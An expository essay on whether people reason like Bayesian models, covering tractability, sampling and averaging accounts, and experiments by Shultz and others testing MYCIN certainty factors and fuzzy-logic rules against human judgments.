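Many researchers who propose Bayesian models of thought respond to this problem by saying that the mind only approximates Bayesian inference. In a 2011 letter, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij object that approximation does not make the models tractable. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, a step in many models of vision, language and the understanding of other people's actions. Given a network and some observations, the task is to find the most probable combination of true and false values for a set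 of hypotheses. This is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to find a combination whose probability is close to the maximum, or one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, whatever threshold between 0 and 1 is chosen.

Programs that approximate Bayesian inference often run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that they do so only on inputs for which the problem is tractable. Because the model is stated for every possible network, they recommend that modelers state the limited range of networks on which the program works and prove that the problem is tractable within it.

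One such restriction is on tree-width, which measures how many items have to be considered jointly. The doctor had to track disease and fever together until she had dealt with every symptom that depends on both. If she never has to track more than a few items together, she can work through a network cluster by cluster. In a chain of 20 yes/no items, where each depends only on the one before, she never needs a table for more than two items at a time. Her tables then have fewer than 80 entries in all, compared with over a million combinations of the 20 items. Exact inference is tractable if tree-width is low and each item has a limited number of values, according to *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016).

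That restriction makes the exact calculation tractable without approximation. Sampling may still help in some cases. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, one can quickly draw samples from some distributions whose probabilities can't be calculated quickly. But this doesn't hold for belief networks in general.

These proofs don't show whether everyday problems have low tree-width, which is an empirical question. Halford and colleagues' findings suggest that people might handle only networks that break up into clusters of about four variables. If so, the calculations would be tractable, but people would make mistakes when the clusters overlap too much to be treated separately.

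### Describing answers without the calculation

The main reply to these counts is that a norm can accurately describe how people reason even if they don't carry out its calculations. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) distinguish rational description, the claim that reasoning fits the norm, from rational calculation, the claim that people compute it. They compare rational description to using aerodynamics to help explain the shape of a bird's wing, which may be close to the best possible design even though the bird calculates nothing.

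Their main example is Take-the-Best, a rule that Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed for judging which of two German cities is larger. If a person recognizes only one of the cities, she picks that one. Otherwise she checks features such as having a soccer team or being a state capital, starting with the one that best predicts size. She stops at the first feature that only one of the cities has and picks that city. She needs to hold only one feature in mind at a time, yet in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulations the rule did as well as linear regression, which weighs all nine features. They argued that reasoning should be judged by its success in the environment and not by classical norms. Chater and colleagues reply that the norms are needed to explain why the rule succeeds. In their own simulations, several other kinds of model did about as well as Take-the-Best, so its accuracy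 is weak evidence that people use it.

This reply greatly weakens the objection based on memory, but it works less well against the one based on intractability. If no fast method solves a problem even approximately, no shortcut does either. A psychologist who describes people as approximately Bayesian therefore has to limit the description to problems on which some process that needs little computation does well. Kwisthout and colleagues ask for much the same limit, and say explicitly that they do not want to discredit Bayesian models.

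### Deciding from a few samples

One process that takes little computation is to imagine a few possibilities, with the more probable ones coming to mind more often, and act on those. Vul, Goodman and colleagues argue in *One and Done?* (2014) that people often reason this way. Going through every hypothesis quickly becomes impractical as problems grow, since six variables might cause one another in over three million ways and ten objects can be sorted into groups in over 100,000 ways.

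Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which people studied examples of two categories, A and B, and then classified new items. For each item, the share of people who answered A almost exactly matched the probability from a Bayesian model that averages over all the rules that might define the categories. But each person's pattern of answers across seven test items did not fit that model. Each person seemed to have adopted one or a few rules, with more people adopting the more probable rules. Likewise, in the everyday predictions that Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected, the spread of individual answers matched the whole posterior distribution.

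Mozer, Pashler and Homaei proposed a rival account of those predictions in which each person draws on two remembered examples. They would have accepted a model that needed 20 samples as a version of the Bayesian account, but they considered one that needed only two a different theory. Statisticians who use sampling typically draw hundreds or thousands of samples. Vul and colleagues answer that a few samples often lead to a decision almost as good as one based on the full distribution, and that drawing more may not be worth the time.

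### A worked resource-rational analysis

That answer is an example of resource-rational analysis, which derives the best strategy for a reasoner with limited time, memory and computation. Horvitz had already proposed that the value of a computation depends on how much it improves the decision and how much harm the delay does, so a rough method can be better than a complete one.

Suppose the evidence makes A 70% probable and B 30%, and a woman has to bet on one of them. She cannot calculate these probabilities, but she can draw samples, each of which is A with a probability of 0.7, and bet on whichever comes up more often. If she draws one sample, she bets on A 70% of the time and on B 30% of the time, so her chance of being right is

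0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

With three samples, the probability that A has the majority is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so her chance of being right is 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 0.61. Someone who did the full calculation would always bet on A and be right 70% of the time.

Now suppose each sample takes one second, and the rest of the decision, such as reading the question and placing the bet, takes either 10 or 100 seconds. She wants as many right answers per hour as possible.

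| Samples | Chance of being right | Right answers per hour, other steps 10 seconds | Right answers per hour, other steps 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 180 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 190 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 61% | 170 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 63% | 152 | 21.8 |
| 7 | 65% | 138 | 21.9 |
| 9 | 66% | 125 | 21.8 |

One sample is best when the other steps are quick, although it makes her wrong 42% of the time, and seven are best when they are slow. The analysis therefore yields a testable prediction that people will sample more when the other steps of a decision take longer.

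The result depends heavily on the assumed penalty for computation. A researcher who set the penalty per sample after seeing the data could justify almost any number of samples, so the penalty has to be measured separately or has to predict behavior in new tasks. Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, derived models of this kind for several biases, including anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to the number they started from. He estimated that people's decisions are on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be, so not all their errors can be explained as good use of limited resources. He also proposes resource-rationality as a standard for how people should reason, which needs a separate argument.

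Taking only a few samples does not avoid intractability either. In the guest problem, even one sample from the possible lists, given that all the conditions hold, would be an acceptable guest list, which is hard to find. Vul and colleagues assume that people can draw samples. That may be reasonable for baking times, which people can recall from experience, but less so for explanations they have to construct.

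### Averaging instead of multiplying

People may also replace an operation that probability theory requires with an easier one. In 2009 Peter Juslin, Håkan Nilsson and Anders Winman proposed that people tend to add or average probabilities where they should multiply them. *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats* (Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues, 2011) traces this to the limits of working memory. Because a person considers one piece of information at a time, without reconsidering earlier pieces, the size of each adjustment to her running estimate depends only on the new piece.

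Such a process can add probabilities correctly, but it can't generally multiply them, because the right adjustment for the second event then depends on the probability of the first. Suppose the second event has a probability of 0.1. If the two events exclude each other, she finds the probability that either happens by adding 0.1, whatever the first one's probability was. If they are independent, then to find the probability that both happen she has to subtract 0.81 when the first has a probability of 0.9, but only 0.45 when it has a probability of 0.5.

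The theory accounts for two well-known errors. The first is neglect of the base rate. In one example, 2% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 96% of those who have it and 8% of those who don't. Someone who tests positive has about a 20% chance of having the disease. A person who starts at 96% and moves a third of the way toward the base rate of 2% reaches about 65%. She would seem to be largely neglecting the base rate, even though she has used it. The second error is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more probable than B alone. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B has a probability of 0.1, averaging them gives 0.5 for "A and B", which is higher than the probability of B, while multiplying them gives 0.09.

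Juslin and colleagues tested the theory by restating problems in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In the mammography problem, the base-10 logarithm of the prior odds of 1 to 99 is about -2.00, and that of the likelihood ratio of 8.3 is about 0.92. Their sum is -1.08, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. In three experiments, formats that let people reach the answer by adding reduced the biases. People quickly learned to give correct answers with these formats but had great difficulty learning to do so with formats that required multiplying. Adding two logarithms involves as many quantities as multiplying two ratios, so counting the items a person must hold in memory isn't enough to show how hard a calculation is.

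Averaging can also be sensible when the inputs are unreliable. Sundh and Denrell, in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates*, report an earlier finding that when people know two probabilities only roughly, a suitably weighted average of the two correlates better with the true joint probability than their product does. But a high correlation requires only that the estimates rise and fall with the true values, so an average may help someone pick the more probable of two combinations and still be much too high to base a bet on.

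Bayes' rule still describes the group if people sample, because their answers scatter around the Bayesian ones. If people average instead, their answers are off in a predictable direction, and collecting more answers won't remove the error.

### Measuring the effect of memory

If working memory limits people's reasoning, those with less of it should make larger errors. When people separately judge the probability of each of several competing explanations, the total often exceeds 100%. In 2003 the psychologists Michael Dougherty and Jennifer Hunter found that the excess was larger among people with smaller working memories.

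A likely reason is that people compare each explanation only with the alternatives they have in mind. Suppose an illness has eight equally likely causes. Someone who judges one cause and can think of only three others will give it a probability of one in four instead of one in eight. If she does this for all eight, her answers add up to 200%. But the finding is a correlation, and people with larger working memories may differ in other ways that improve their judgments.

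A more recent experiment separated the search for evidence from its use. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had 46 people play 100 games each. Each game had four buttons, one that showed red 90% of the time and three that showed it 50% of the time. Players pressed one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then said which button favored red.

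The Bayesian method requires a player to track four probabilities, one for each button, which start at 25% each. If the player presses A and sees red, the probability that A is the biased button rises to 37.5% and each of the others falls to about 21%. A second red from A would then raise its probability to 52%, while a green would lower it to 11%. To choose the next press, the player needs only these four probabilities, because always pressing the available button that currently seems most likely to be biased is exactly as good as the best possible plan. The researchers established this by computer, checking all 490,314 different tallies of reds and greens that up to 15 rounds can produce. The result depends on the settings of the game, but in the other settings they tried, the rule was never more than about a quarter of a percentage point worse than the best plan.

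The best possible player would succeed in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, with individuals ranging from roughly 37% to 77%. To find out why, the researchers calculated how often each player would have been right if she had made the best use of the colors she had seen. Poor choices of button lowered the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, and poor use of the evidence at the end lowered it by 5.8.

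Forgetting is one possible cause of the larger loss. The researchers fitted a model with a memory parameter, which is 0 when a player gives all rounds equal weight, positive when recent rounds count for more, and negative when early rounds do. At 0.1, evidence from ten rounds ago has 37% of its full weight. The best of the language models that also played the game had values close to 0. The researchers fitted people only as a group, so we can't tell from the values whether players who forgot more also did worse. In simulations, distorting memory in either direction worsened both the button presses and the final answers, whereas making the final choice more random worsened only the final answers. People pressed the buttons nearly as well as possible, so their pattern of errors points to inconsistent final choices more than to badly distorted memory. This evidence is indirect because the experiment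 did not vary how much people had to remember.

### What the counts can exclude

Counting memory and computation can rule out some accounts of the process people use to reason. Nobody working without aids keeps 1,024 weights in mind, so a process model that requires them is wrong for ordinary reasoning. The same is true of a model that uses belief functions in their general form, since ten diseases form 1,023 non-empty sets and each may need a weight. Someone whose evidence supports only a few of those sets could manage. The intractability results also rule out the claim that people can solve certain problems, such as finding the most probable explanation, in every possible network, unless fast methods exist for NP-hard problems.

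Counts of memory and computation seldom rule out a norm as an approximate description of people's answers to a limited range of problems. A psychologist who proposes such a description still has to say which problems it covers and how far people's answers may depart from it, because otherwise no evidence could contradict it. On small problems with conditionally independent findings, probability, certainty factors and possibility measures require similar amounts of working memory, so choosing among them requires experiments in which they predict different judgments.

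## Testing certainty factors against people's judgments

Few experiments had compared certainty factors with people's judgments when Shultz began testing them. Certainty factors had become the standard way to manage uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty Factor Model* (2016), but they had hardly any psychological support. In *Managing Uncertainty in Rule-based Reasoning*, Shultz, Zelazo and Engelberg (1989) could cite only the anecdotal testimony of one expert diagnostician. Tonn and Goeltz (1990) wrote in *Psychological validity of uncertainty combining rules in expert systems* that researchers had paid little attention to whether any method of managing uncertainty in such systems matched human thinking.

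### Three choices in rule-based reasoning

Suppose a doctor believes that fever, headache and a stiff neck together point to meningitis, but isn't sure that her patient has all three. She has to turn her certainty about the three conditions into a single number (summarizing) and weaken the conclusion accordingly (scaling). If another rule also bears on meningitis, she has to merge the two results (combining).

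MYCIN gave conditions linked by "and" the lowest certainty among them, since all of them must hold for the rule to apply. It gave conditions linked by "or" the highest. Fuzzy logic uses the same minimum and maximum. MYCIN then multiplied this combined certainty, c, by m, the certainty the conclusion would have if the conditions were certain, so the conclusion got m × c. When c was negative, the rule had no effect.

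For combining, let x and y be the certainties that two rules give to the same conclusion. MYCIN's formula has three parts:

- x + y − xy, if both are positive
- x + y + xy, if both are negative
- (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)), if one is positive and the other negative

Two rules that each give 0.5 therefore combine to 0.75. MYCIN's builders added the divisor in the third part around 1977. Before that, the program subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. In an example from *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, eight or nine favorable rules raise a conclusion to 0.999, and then a single unfavorable rule of 0.8 cuts it to 0.199, just below MYCIN's 0.2 cutoff for disregarding a belief. The builders found this counterintuitive, and it sometimes led the program to wrong conclusions. With the divisor, the result is 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99.

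Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, a paper from 1986, derived a single formula that covers all three cases:

(x + y) / (1 + xy)

Two rules with certainty factors of 0.5 each now combine to 0.8 instead of 0.75. Heckerman found that the two formulas usually differ by no more than a few percent.

The certainty of a conclusion can depend on whether someone stores her knowledge as one "or" rule or as several separate rules. Suppose any of three events would make a conclusion 0.5 certain, and the events have certainties of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A single "or" rule uses only the highest certainty, giving 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Three separate rules give 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10, which MYCIN's formula combines to about 0.60. Shultz and colleagues explain that taking the maximum treats the events as completely correlated, so the weaker ones add nothing, while combining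 separate rules treats them as independent evidence.

### Summarizing and scaling within a rule

In their first experiment, Shultz and colleagues gave people rules about unnamed events. In one item, event D is highly certain to happen if event A, B or C happens. A is highly certain to happen, B moderately certain and C slightly certain. People rated how certain they were that at least one of A, B and C would happen, and then how certain they were that D would. Because people differ in what they mean by "highly certain", everyone also marked on a scale how much certainty each phrase expressed. The researchers used each person's marks to calculate what that person should answer under each model.

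They compared eight ways of summarizing the conditions. For each one, the table shows the result when the three events have certainties of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the average correlation between its predictions and people's ratings. "Sum minus overlap" is the usual rule for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens.

| Summarizing model | "And" | "Or" | Mean correlation |
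|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for "and", maximum for "or" | 0.20 | 0.80 | .728 |
| Product for "and", sum minus overlap for "or" | 0.08 | 0.92 | .706 |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.80 | .322 |
| Sum minus overlap | 0.92 | 0.92 | .319 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | .288 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.50 | .216 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.08 | .170 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | .129 |

The six models at the bottom give the same answer for "and" as for "or", and the researchers scored them on both kinds of item together. The large drop from .706 to .322 therefore shows mainly that people distinguish "and" from "or". The minimum's score of .129 is not evidence against using it for "and", since the best-scoring model does this.

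The top two models had similar correlations, so the researchers compared how widely the predictions and the ratings were spread. The variance of people's ratings was .073, compared with .091 for the minimum/maximum model's predictions and .166 for those of the product model, which lie closer to the ends of the scale. This favors the minimum and maximum, but not decisively, because people who multiplied certainties and were reluctant to use the ends of the scale would also produce ratings with a small variance. Earlier studies had also supported other rules for "and". Barclay and Beach found support for the product in 1972, and Wyer found support for a compromise between the product and the mean in 1976.

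Shultz and colleagues add that the minimum and maximum would explain the older finding that people overestimate the chance that several events all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one does. The minimum of several certainties is never lower than their product, and the maximum is never higher than their sum minus the overlap. The usual explanation was that people anchor on the certainty of one event and then adjust, but this does not specify how far they adjust, so it makes no exact predictions to compare.

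For scaling, multiplication predicted the ratings of D better than averaging did. With multiplication, the mean correlation was .702 when the researchers used people's own ratings of the conditions and .634 when they used the minimum and maximum. Averaging would also be a strange policy, because it can give a conclusion some certainty when nothing supports the rule's condition. If a rule gives its conclusion a certainty of 0.8 when the condition is certain, and the condition's certainty is 0, averaging gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.4.

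### Combining two rules

The second experiment gave people two rules about the same event, described as independent sources of evidence. For example, if A happens, C is moderately certain to happen, and if B happens, C is moderately certain not to happen. People then rated C. The researchers compared MYCIN's and Heckerman's formulas with the simpler methods of taking the mean, maximum or minimum of the results.

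The maximum and minimum did worst, with average correlations of .694 and .723. MYCIN's formula reached .858 and the mean .835, with Heckerman's formula in between, but these three did not differ statistically significantly. The researchers therefore compared the size of the ratings, ignoring their sign. When two rules each give 0.4, the mean is 0.4, but MYCIN's formula gives 0.64 and Heckerman's 0.69, because each rule adds to the other. People's ratings averaged .378 in size. Heckerman's formula predicted .380 and MYCIN's .362, while the mean predicted only .189.

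These figures rule out averaging, but they fit addition, a simpler rule that the researchers did not test. The sum of two certainties is twice their mean, so addition would correlate with the ratings at the same .835, and its predictions would average .378 in size, exactly as people's ratings do. Heckerman's formula divides this sum by 1 + xy, which is close to 1 when the evidence is weak, so the two rules are then hard to distinguish. With two rules of 0.8, addition gives 1.6, which is off the scale, and the formula gives 0.98. A test of the formula therefore needs several items with strong evidence on the same side.

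In both experiments, the models predicted some people's ratings better than others', but the models that did best for one person tended to do best for the rest. In the first experiment, individuals' mean correlations ranged from .04 to .64. Shultz and colleagues suggest that the people with low correlations may have been confused or careless rather than using a different method.

### All three steps together

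A critic at the conference where Shultz presented these experiments objected that they broke the problem into unrealistically small parts. Shultz addressed this objection in the 1990 experiment by using items that required summarizing, scaling and combining at once. He gave 44 university students 12 items, each with two rules about an event X. The students marked their answers on a 16-centimeter line that ran from "certain not to happen" to "certain to happen", with "uncertain" in the middle.

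In one item, X is highly certain to happen if A, B and C all happen. X is moderately certain not to happen if D, E or F happens. A and D are highly certain to happen, B and E moderately certain, and C and F slightly certain. Suppose a student's marks put "highly" at 0.8, "moderately" at 0.5 and "slightly" at 0.2. The model that had won in 1989 then gives:

- First rule: the minimum is 0.2, and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
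- Second rule: the maximum is 0.8, and 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.40
- Combined by Heckerman's formula: (0.16 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.064) = −0.26

MYCIN's formula gives −0.24 / 0.84, or −0.29. The student should therefore mark the line about two centimeters to the left of the middle.

Shultz compared this model with one that takes the mean at every step, because some students had said they did this. The mean of the conditions is 0.5 in both rules. Averaging that with the strength of the conclusion gives 0.65 for the first rule and 0.5 for the second. The second rule counts against X, so the final mean is (0.65 − 0.5) / 2, or about +0.08, which is slightly to the right of the middle. This assumes that the student makes the second result negative after averaging. If she averages 0.5 with −0.5 instead, the second rule gives 0 and the final answer is about +0.33.

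The 1989 model's predictions correlated with the students' answers at .75 on average, compared with .65 for averaging, a statistically significant difference. The two models' predictions also correlated with each other at .877, and when Shultz controlled for this overlap, the correlation between averaging and the answers disappeared (−.03). Controlling for averaging instead leaves his own model with a correlation of about .49. So averaging seems to have predicted the answers only because it resembles the better model. But Shultz used figures averaged over all the students, so a few of them may really have used averaging, as they said, though he reports that their answers did not always confirm it.

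### Why the combining formula agrees with Bayes' rule

Heckerman's formula is Bayes' rule in a different notation. Convert a certainty factor x into a likelihood ratio L as follows:

L = (1 + x) / (1 − x)

A certainty factor of 0 becomes a ratio of 1, meaning the evidence makes no difference. A factor of 0.8 becomes 9, and −0.8 becomes 1/9. A ratio L converts back to the certainty factor x = (L − 1) / (L + 1).

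If two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihood ratios. For certainty factors x and y, the product is

(1 + x)(1 + y) / [(1 − x)(1 − y)] = (1 + xy + x + y) / (1 + xy − x − y)

A ratio written as a fraction converts back into a certainty factor equal to the numerator minus the denominator, divided by their sum. The difference is 2(x + y) and the sum is 2(1 + xy), so the result is (x + y) / (1 + xy), which is Heckerman's formula. In the item above, 0.16 becomes a ratio of 1.38 and −0.40 becomes 0.43. Their product is 0.59, which converts back to −0.26.

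MYCIN's own formula also multiplies likelihood ratios, but it uses a different conversion, in which a factor of 0.8 means a ratio of 5 instead of 9. Heckerman showed that infinitely many conversions would work. Both formulas therefore follow Bayes' rule, but their numbers mean different things. MYCIN's inventors had originally defined a certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt that favorable evidence removes, or the share of the existing belief that unfavorable evidence removes. Under that definition, the result depends on the order of the evidence. If a hypothesis starts at 40%, evidence of 0.7 followed by evidence of −0.5 leaves it at 41%, but the reverse order leaves it at 76%.

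Heckerman interprets a certainty factor as a measure of change in belief. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the same point about the original definition. In the mammography problem, each positive test has a certainty factor of 0.79, and two independent ones combine to 0.97. After both tests, the woman's chance of having cancer is 41%, because it was 1% before them. If it had been 50% before the tests, it would be almost 99% after them.

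Shultz asked students how certain X was, not how much the rules had changed their minds. The two measures are equivalent only for someone who starts at 50%, because a final probability of p then corresponds to a certainty factor of 2p − 1. It is reasonable to assume that students started there, since X was an unnamed event and the middle of the response line was labeled "uncertain". But if they all started at 50%, the experiment could not test whether people leave out the prior, as certainty factors do.

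The other two steps agree with probability theory less well than the combining step. Heckerman notes that MYCIN's use of the minimum and maximum violates conditional independence, and that its scaling rule has no probabilistic interpretation. Multiplication is correct in one special case, when a condition being false counts against the conclusion exactly as strongly as its being true counts in favor. In his example, being an extrovert supports doing social work with a factor of 0.4, and not being one counts against it with a factor of −0.4. Enjoying solo backpacking trips has a factor of −0.5 for being an extrovert. Probability theory gives −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2 for social work. MYCIN gives 0, because it does not apply a rule whose condition is probably false.

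### When the agreement breaks down

Even the combining step agrees with Bayes' rule only if the evidence is conditionally independent and the rules form a tree. In a tree, no piece of evidence bears on two hypotheses, and no two chains of rules lead from the same evidence to the same conclusion. Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) argue in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* that real problems rarely meet these conditions.

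In one of their examples, a man has one of two urns. The first contains one white ball and two black ones, and the second contains two white and one black. If he puts each ball back after drawing it, a black ball always doubles the odds that he has the first urn, so one certainty factor is enough. If he keeps the balls out, no single certainty factor for "black" can be right, because a second black ball proves that he has the first urn, while a black ball drawn after a white one is much weaker evidence.

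With three urns, putting the balls back does not guarantee the independence that certainty factors require. Suppose one urn has only black balls, one has only white balls, and one has equal numbers of both. At first, drawing a black ball does not change the probability of the mixed urn. But after a white ball has ruled out the all-black urn, drawing a black ball proves that the urn is the mixed one. The certainty factor for a black ball therefore goes from 0 to 1. The draws are conditionally independent given each of the three urns, but not given "any urn except the mixed one", and certainty factors require independence in both cases. The same problem can arise whenever there are more than two rival hypotheses, as when a doctor considers four bacteria.

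Another example violates the requirement that rules form a tree. Holmes hears that his burglar alarm has gone off, which is evidence of a burglary but also of an earthquake. A radio report of an earthquake then makes a burglary much less likely. How strongly the alarm supports a burglary therefore depends on what he knows about the earthquake, and a fixed certainty factor cannot represent this.

None of these complications occurred in the 1990 experiment. Each item concerned whether one event would happen, and the instructions described the two rules as independent evidence. Shultz concluded that the assumptions behind certainty factors are "not disastrous for psychological modeling", but the experiment tested only items that satisfy those assumptions, not cases where the assumptions are false. For such items, Heckerman's formula and Bayes' rule give identical answers, so any evidence that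 the formula describes how people combine evidence supports Bayes' rule equally.

### Weaknesses of the test

The 1990 experiment did not include a Bayesian model of the whole task, and its items did not specify how likely X was if a rule's conditions failed, which such a model needs. With a few assumptions, though, one can work out a Bayesian answer to the item above. If "uncertain" means a 50% chance, then certainties of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 are probabilities of 90%, 75% and 60%. If the events are also independent, the probability that A, B and C all happen is 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.6, or 40.5%, and the probability that at least one of D, E and F happens is 99%.

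Suppose also that failing to meet a rule's conditions counts against its conclusion as strongly as meeting them counts in favor. X then has a 90% chance if A, B and C all happen and a 10% chance otherwise, so the first rule alone makes it 42% likely. The second alone makes it 25.5% likely. Multiplying the odds gives a final probability of about 20%, or a certainty of −0.60, compared with −0.26 for Shultz's model. The two predictions are almost three centimeters apart on the line, so students' answers could have distinguished them.

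The product model in the 1989 experiment was not a substitute for this model because it multiplied certainty factors as if they were probabilities. A certainty of 0.2 on this scale is a probability of 60%, not 20%. Correcting the error would probably not have made the product model fit people's moderate ratings, since its predictions for the example in the table would then range from −0.19 to 0.98, even further from those ratings.

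The 1990 results also consist entirely of correlations, which don't show whether answers are at the right level. Students who moved only half as far from the middle as a model predicted would still correlate with it perfectly. Shultz and his colleagues had noticed this problem in 1989 and also compared the size of people's ratings, but the 1990 paper has no such comparison. Because the only other model it tested ignored the difference between "and" and "or", part or all of the better-fitting model's advantage may come from the summarizing step.

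The wording of the items may have mattered too. In the eight studies in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, with 7,334 participants, people tended to average advisers' numerical forecasts but were more likely to treat verbal forecasts as adding up to a stronger one. Teigen (2022) describes one of these cases in *Combining verbal forecasts*. When two advisers both gave a stock a 60% to 69% chance of rising, most people accepted that range. When both called a rise "rather likely", many concluded that it was "quite likely" or even "very likely". If the prior probability of a rise is 50%, two forecasts of 60% should combine to 69% when the advisers have independent evidence, but stay at 60% when they rely on the same evidence. Shultz expressed certainty in words, so his students may have been more inclined to let the evidence add up than they would have been with numbers.

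Shultz acknowledged that his material was abstract and that more realistic problems might give different results. Schocken (1991), in *Comparing the Validity of Alternative Belief Languages*, used a more realistic problem and included a Bayesian model. Twelve doctoral students and three professors in a decision sciences department read ten fictional resumes and ranked the candidates by their chance of earning tenure there. Schocken then helped each person write rules linking features of a resume to success. The participants stated the strength of each rule as probabilities in one session and as certainty factors in another, two months apart. A computer then used each set of numbers to rank the candidates.

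The Bayesian ranking matched the person's own ranking better than the certainty-factor ranking did for 9 of the 15 people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So there was no sign that certainty factors describe people's judgments better, though a study this small could have missed a real advantage. The comparison also depended on the numbers people stated. A ranking could be poor because the person misjudged the strengths of the rules, even if the combining formula described her thinking well.

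Another experiment suggests that people do misjudge them. In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013) trained 60 employees of the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas to diagnose a fictitious machine from its temperature and pressure. The machine malfunctioned 90% of the time when both were high and at most 20% of the time otherwise. Once the employees were right about 85% of the time, each used one of six methods to build a small expert system that would make the same diagnosis. They could test and correct their systems until they were satisfied.

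When the two readings agreed, the systems that used certainty factors diagnosed 90% of the test cases correctly, about the same as systems that used a simplified form of probability (87%). When only one reading was high, the certainty-factor systems were right 31% of the time, compared with 74% for the probability systems. Answering "working" in every such case would have been right about 80% of the time. The employees had chosen certainty factors that made a malfunction far too likely in these cases, although during training they had been no more inclined than the others to diagnose one.

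This is a problem for Shultz's claim that ordinary reasoners know, at least implicitly, how certain a rule's conclusion would be if its conditions held. The employees knew how the machine behaved but couldn't express it in certainty factors. But they might have had such knowledge without being able to put it into numbers, so the result is stronger evidence against using certainty factors to state what people know than against using them to describe how people think. Vaughan and colleagues also caution that years of experience may produce a different kind of knowledge from a short training session.

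### Shultz's correction to the formula

Shultz thought the formulas for combining evidence still had a flaw. MYCIN's divisor protects a well-supported conclusion from a single contrary rule, but it ignores how much evidence has accumulated on each side. With Heckerman's formula, for instance, one rule of 0.8 gives a certainty of 0.8, and so do two rules of 0.5. A contrary rule of −0.5 then reduces the certainty to 0.5 in either case. Shultz suggested that a conclusion should change less when it rests on more evidence, whether the new evidence is favorable or unfavorable. He left the new formula for later work.

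In this small case, psychological modeling prompted a proposal to change a formal model, but the proposal did not come from his data. As he pointed out, evidence never accumulated in his items, so the correction would not have changed the results. MYCIN's 1977 revision is a better example of human judgment influencing a formula, because the builders made it after seeing results that struck them as wrong.

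According to Bayes' rule, Shultz's correction would be a mistake when the strength of each piece of evidence is known. Two rules with likelihood ratios of 3 multiply the odds by 9, as does one rule with a ratio of 9, so new evidence should change the odds equally in both cases. But the amount of evidence matters when someone is estimating an unknown rate. A person who has seen 2 heads in 3 tosses of a possibly biased coin should revise her estimate of the bias much more after the next toss than someone who has seen 200 heads in 300.

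To test whether people reason as Shultz suggested, an experiment could bring them to the same certainty with either one strong rule or several weak ones, and then add a contrary rule. If they changed their minds less after several weak rules, Heckerman's formula would wrongly describe how they combine evidence, even if it gives the answer they ought to reach.

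## Testing minimum rules, possibility and belief functions

Certainty factors and Bayes' rule give the same answers for independent evidence, so Shultz's experiments could not distinguish them. Fuzzy logic, possibility theory and belief functions differ more from probability and should be easier to distinguish from it, but the results have depended heavily on what researchers asked people to rate and how they analyzed the ratings.

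### Three rules for "and"

A person can know everything about a bathtub and still be unsure how well the term "metallic container" fits it. A degree of membership measures this fit. A doctor who doesn't know which bacterium is causing an infection is unsure about a fact that a laboratory test could reveal, so she needs a degree of belief instead. An experiment on how people combine degrees of membership is therefore only weak evidence about how they combine degrees of belief, even if the formula is the same.

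Fuzzy logic began with degrees of membership. Let x and y be the degrees to which an object belongs to two categories. Gediga, Düntsch and Adams-Webber (2004), in *On the direct scaling approach of eliciting aggregated fuzzy information*, list three early proposals for the degree to which it belongs to both:

- Minimum: min(x, y)
- Product: x × y
- Bounded sum: max(0, x + y − 1)

An object that is metallic to degree 0.8 and a container to degree 0.6 is a metallic container to degree 0.6 under the minimum rule, 0.48 under the product rule and 0.4 under the Łukasiewicz rule. None of the three rules can give a result higher than the lower of the two degrees.

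Early tests gave conflicting results about which rule people follow. In 1977 the psychologist Gregg Oden found some support for the product, while another study cited by Gediga and colleagues supported the minimum, as Shultz's ratings later did. Other studies found strong support for averaging and almost none for rules like the product or minimum. According to *Conjunction and Negation of Natural Concepts* (2014), James Hampton found in the 1980s that people sometimes rate an item as a better member of "A and B" than of either A or B alone. The paper reports similar results from a new experiment. Such ratings are inconsistent with the product, minimum and averaging rules.

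### The compensatory operator

Zimmermann (2001), in *Fuzzy Set Theory and Its Applications*, describes a test that he and two colleagues published in 1979. Sixty students in Aachen, Germany, rated 20 objects as metallic objects, as containers and as metallic containers, in two sessions about three days apart. German has a single word for "metallic container", so the students never saw the word "and". Based on their ratings, a bathtub was metallic to degree 0.55 and a container to degree 0.80. For "metallic container", the minimum rule gives 0.55 and the product rule gives 0.44, but the students' ratings gave 0.67.

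Ratings were higher than the minimum for 15 of the 20 objects. On average they exceeded the minimum by 0.05 and the product by 0.13. Both differences were statistically significant, so the researchers rejected both rules, although the minimum came closer.

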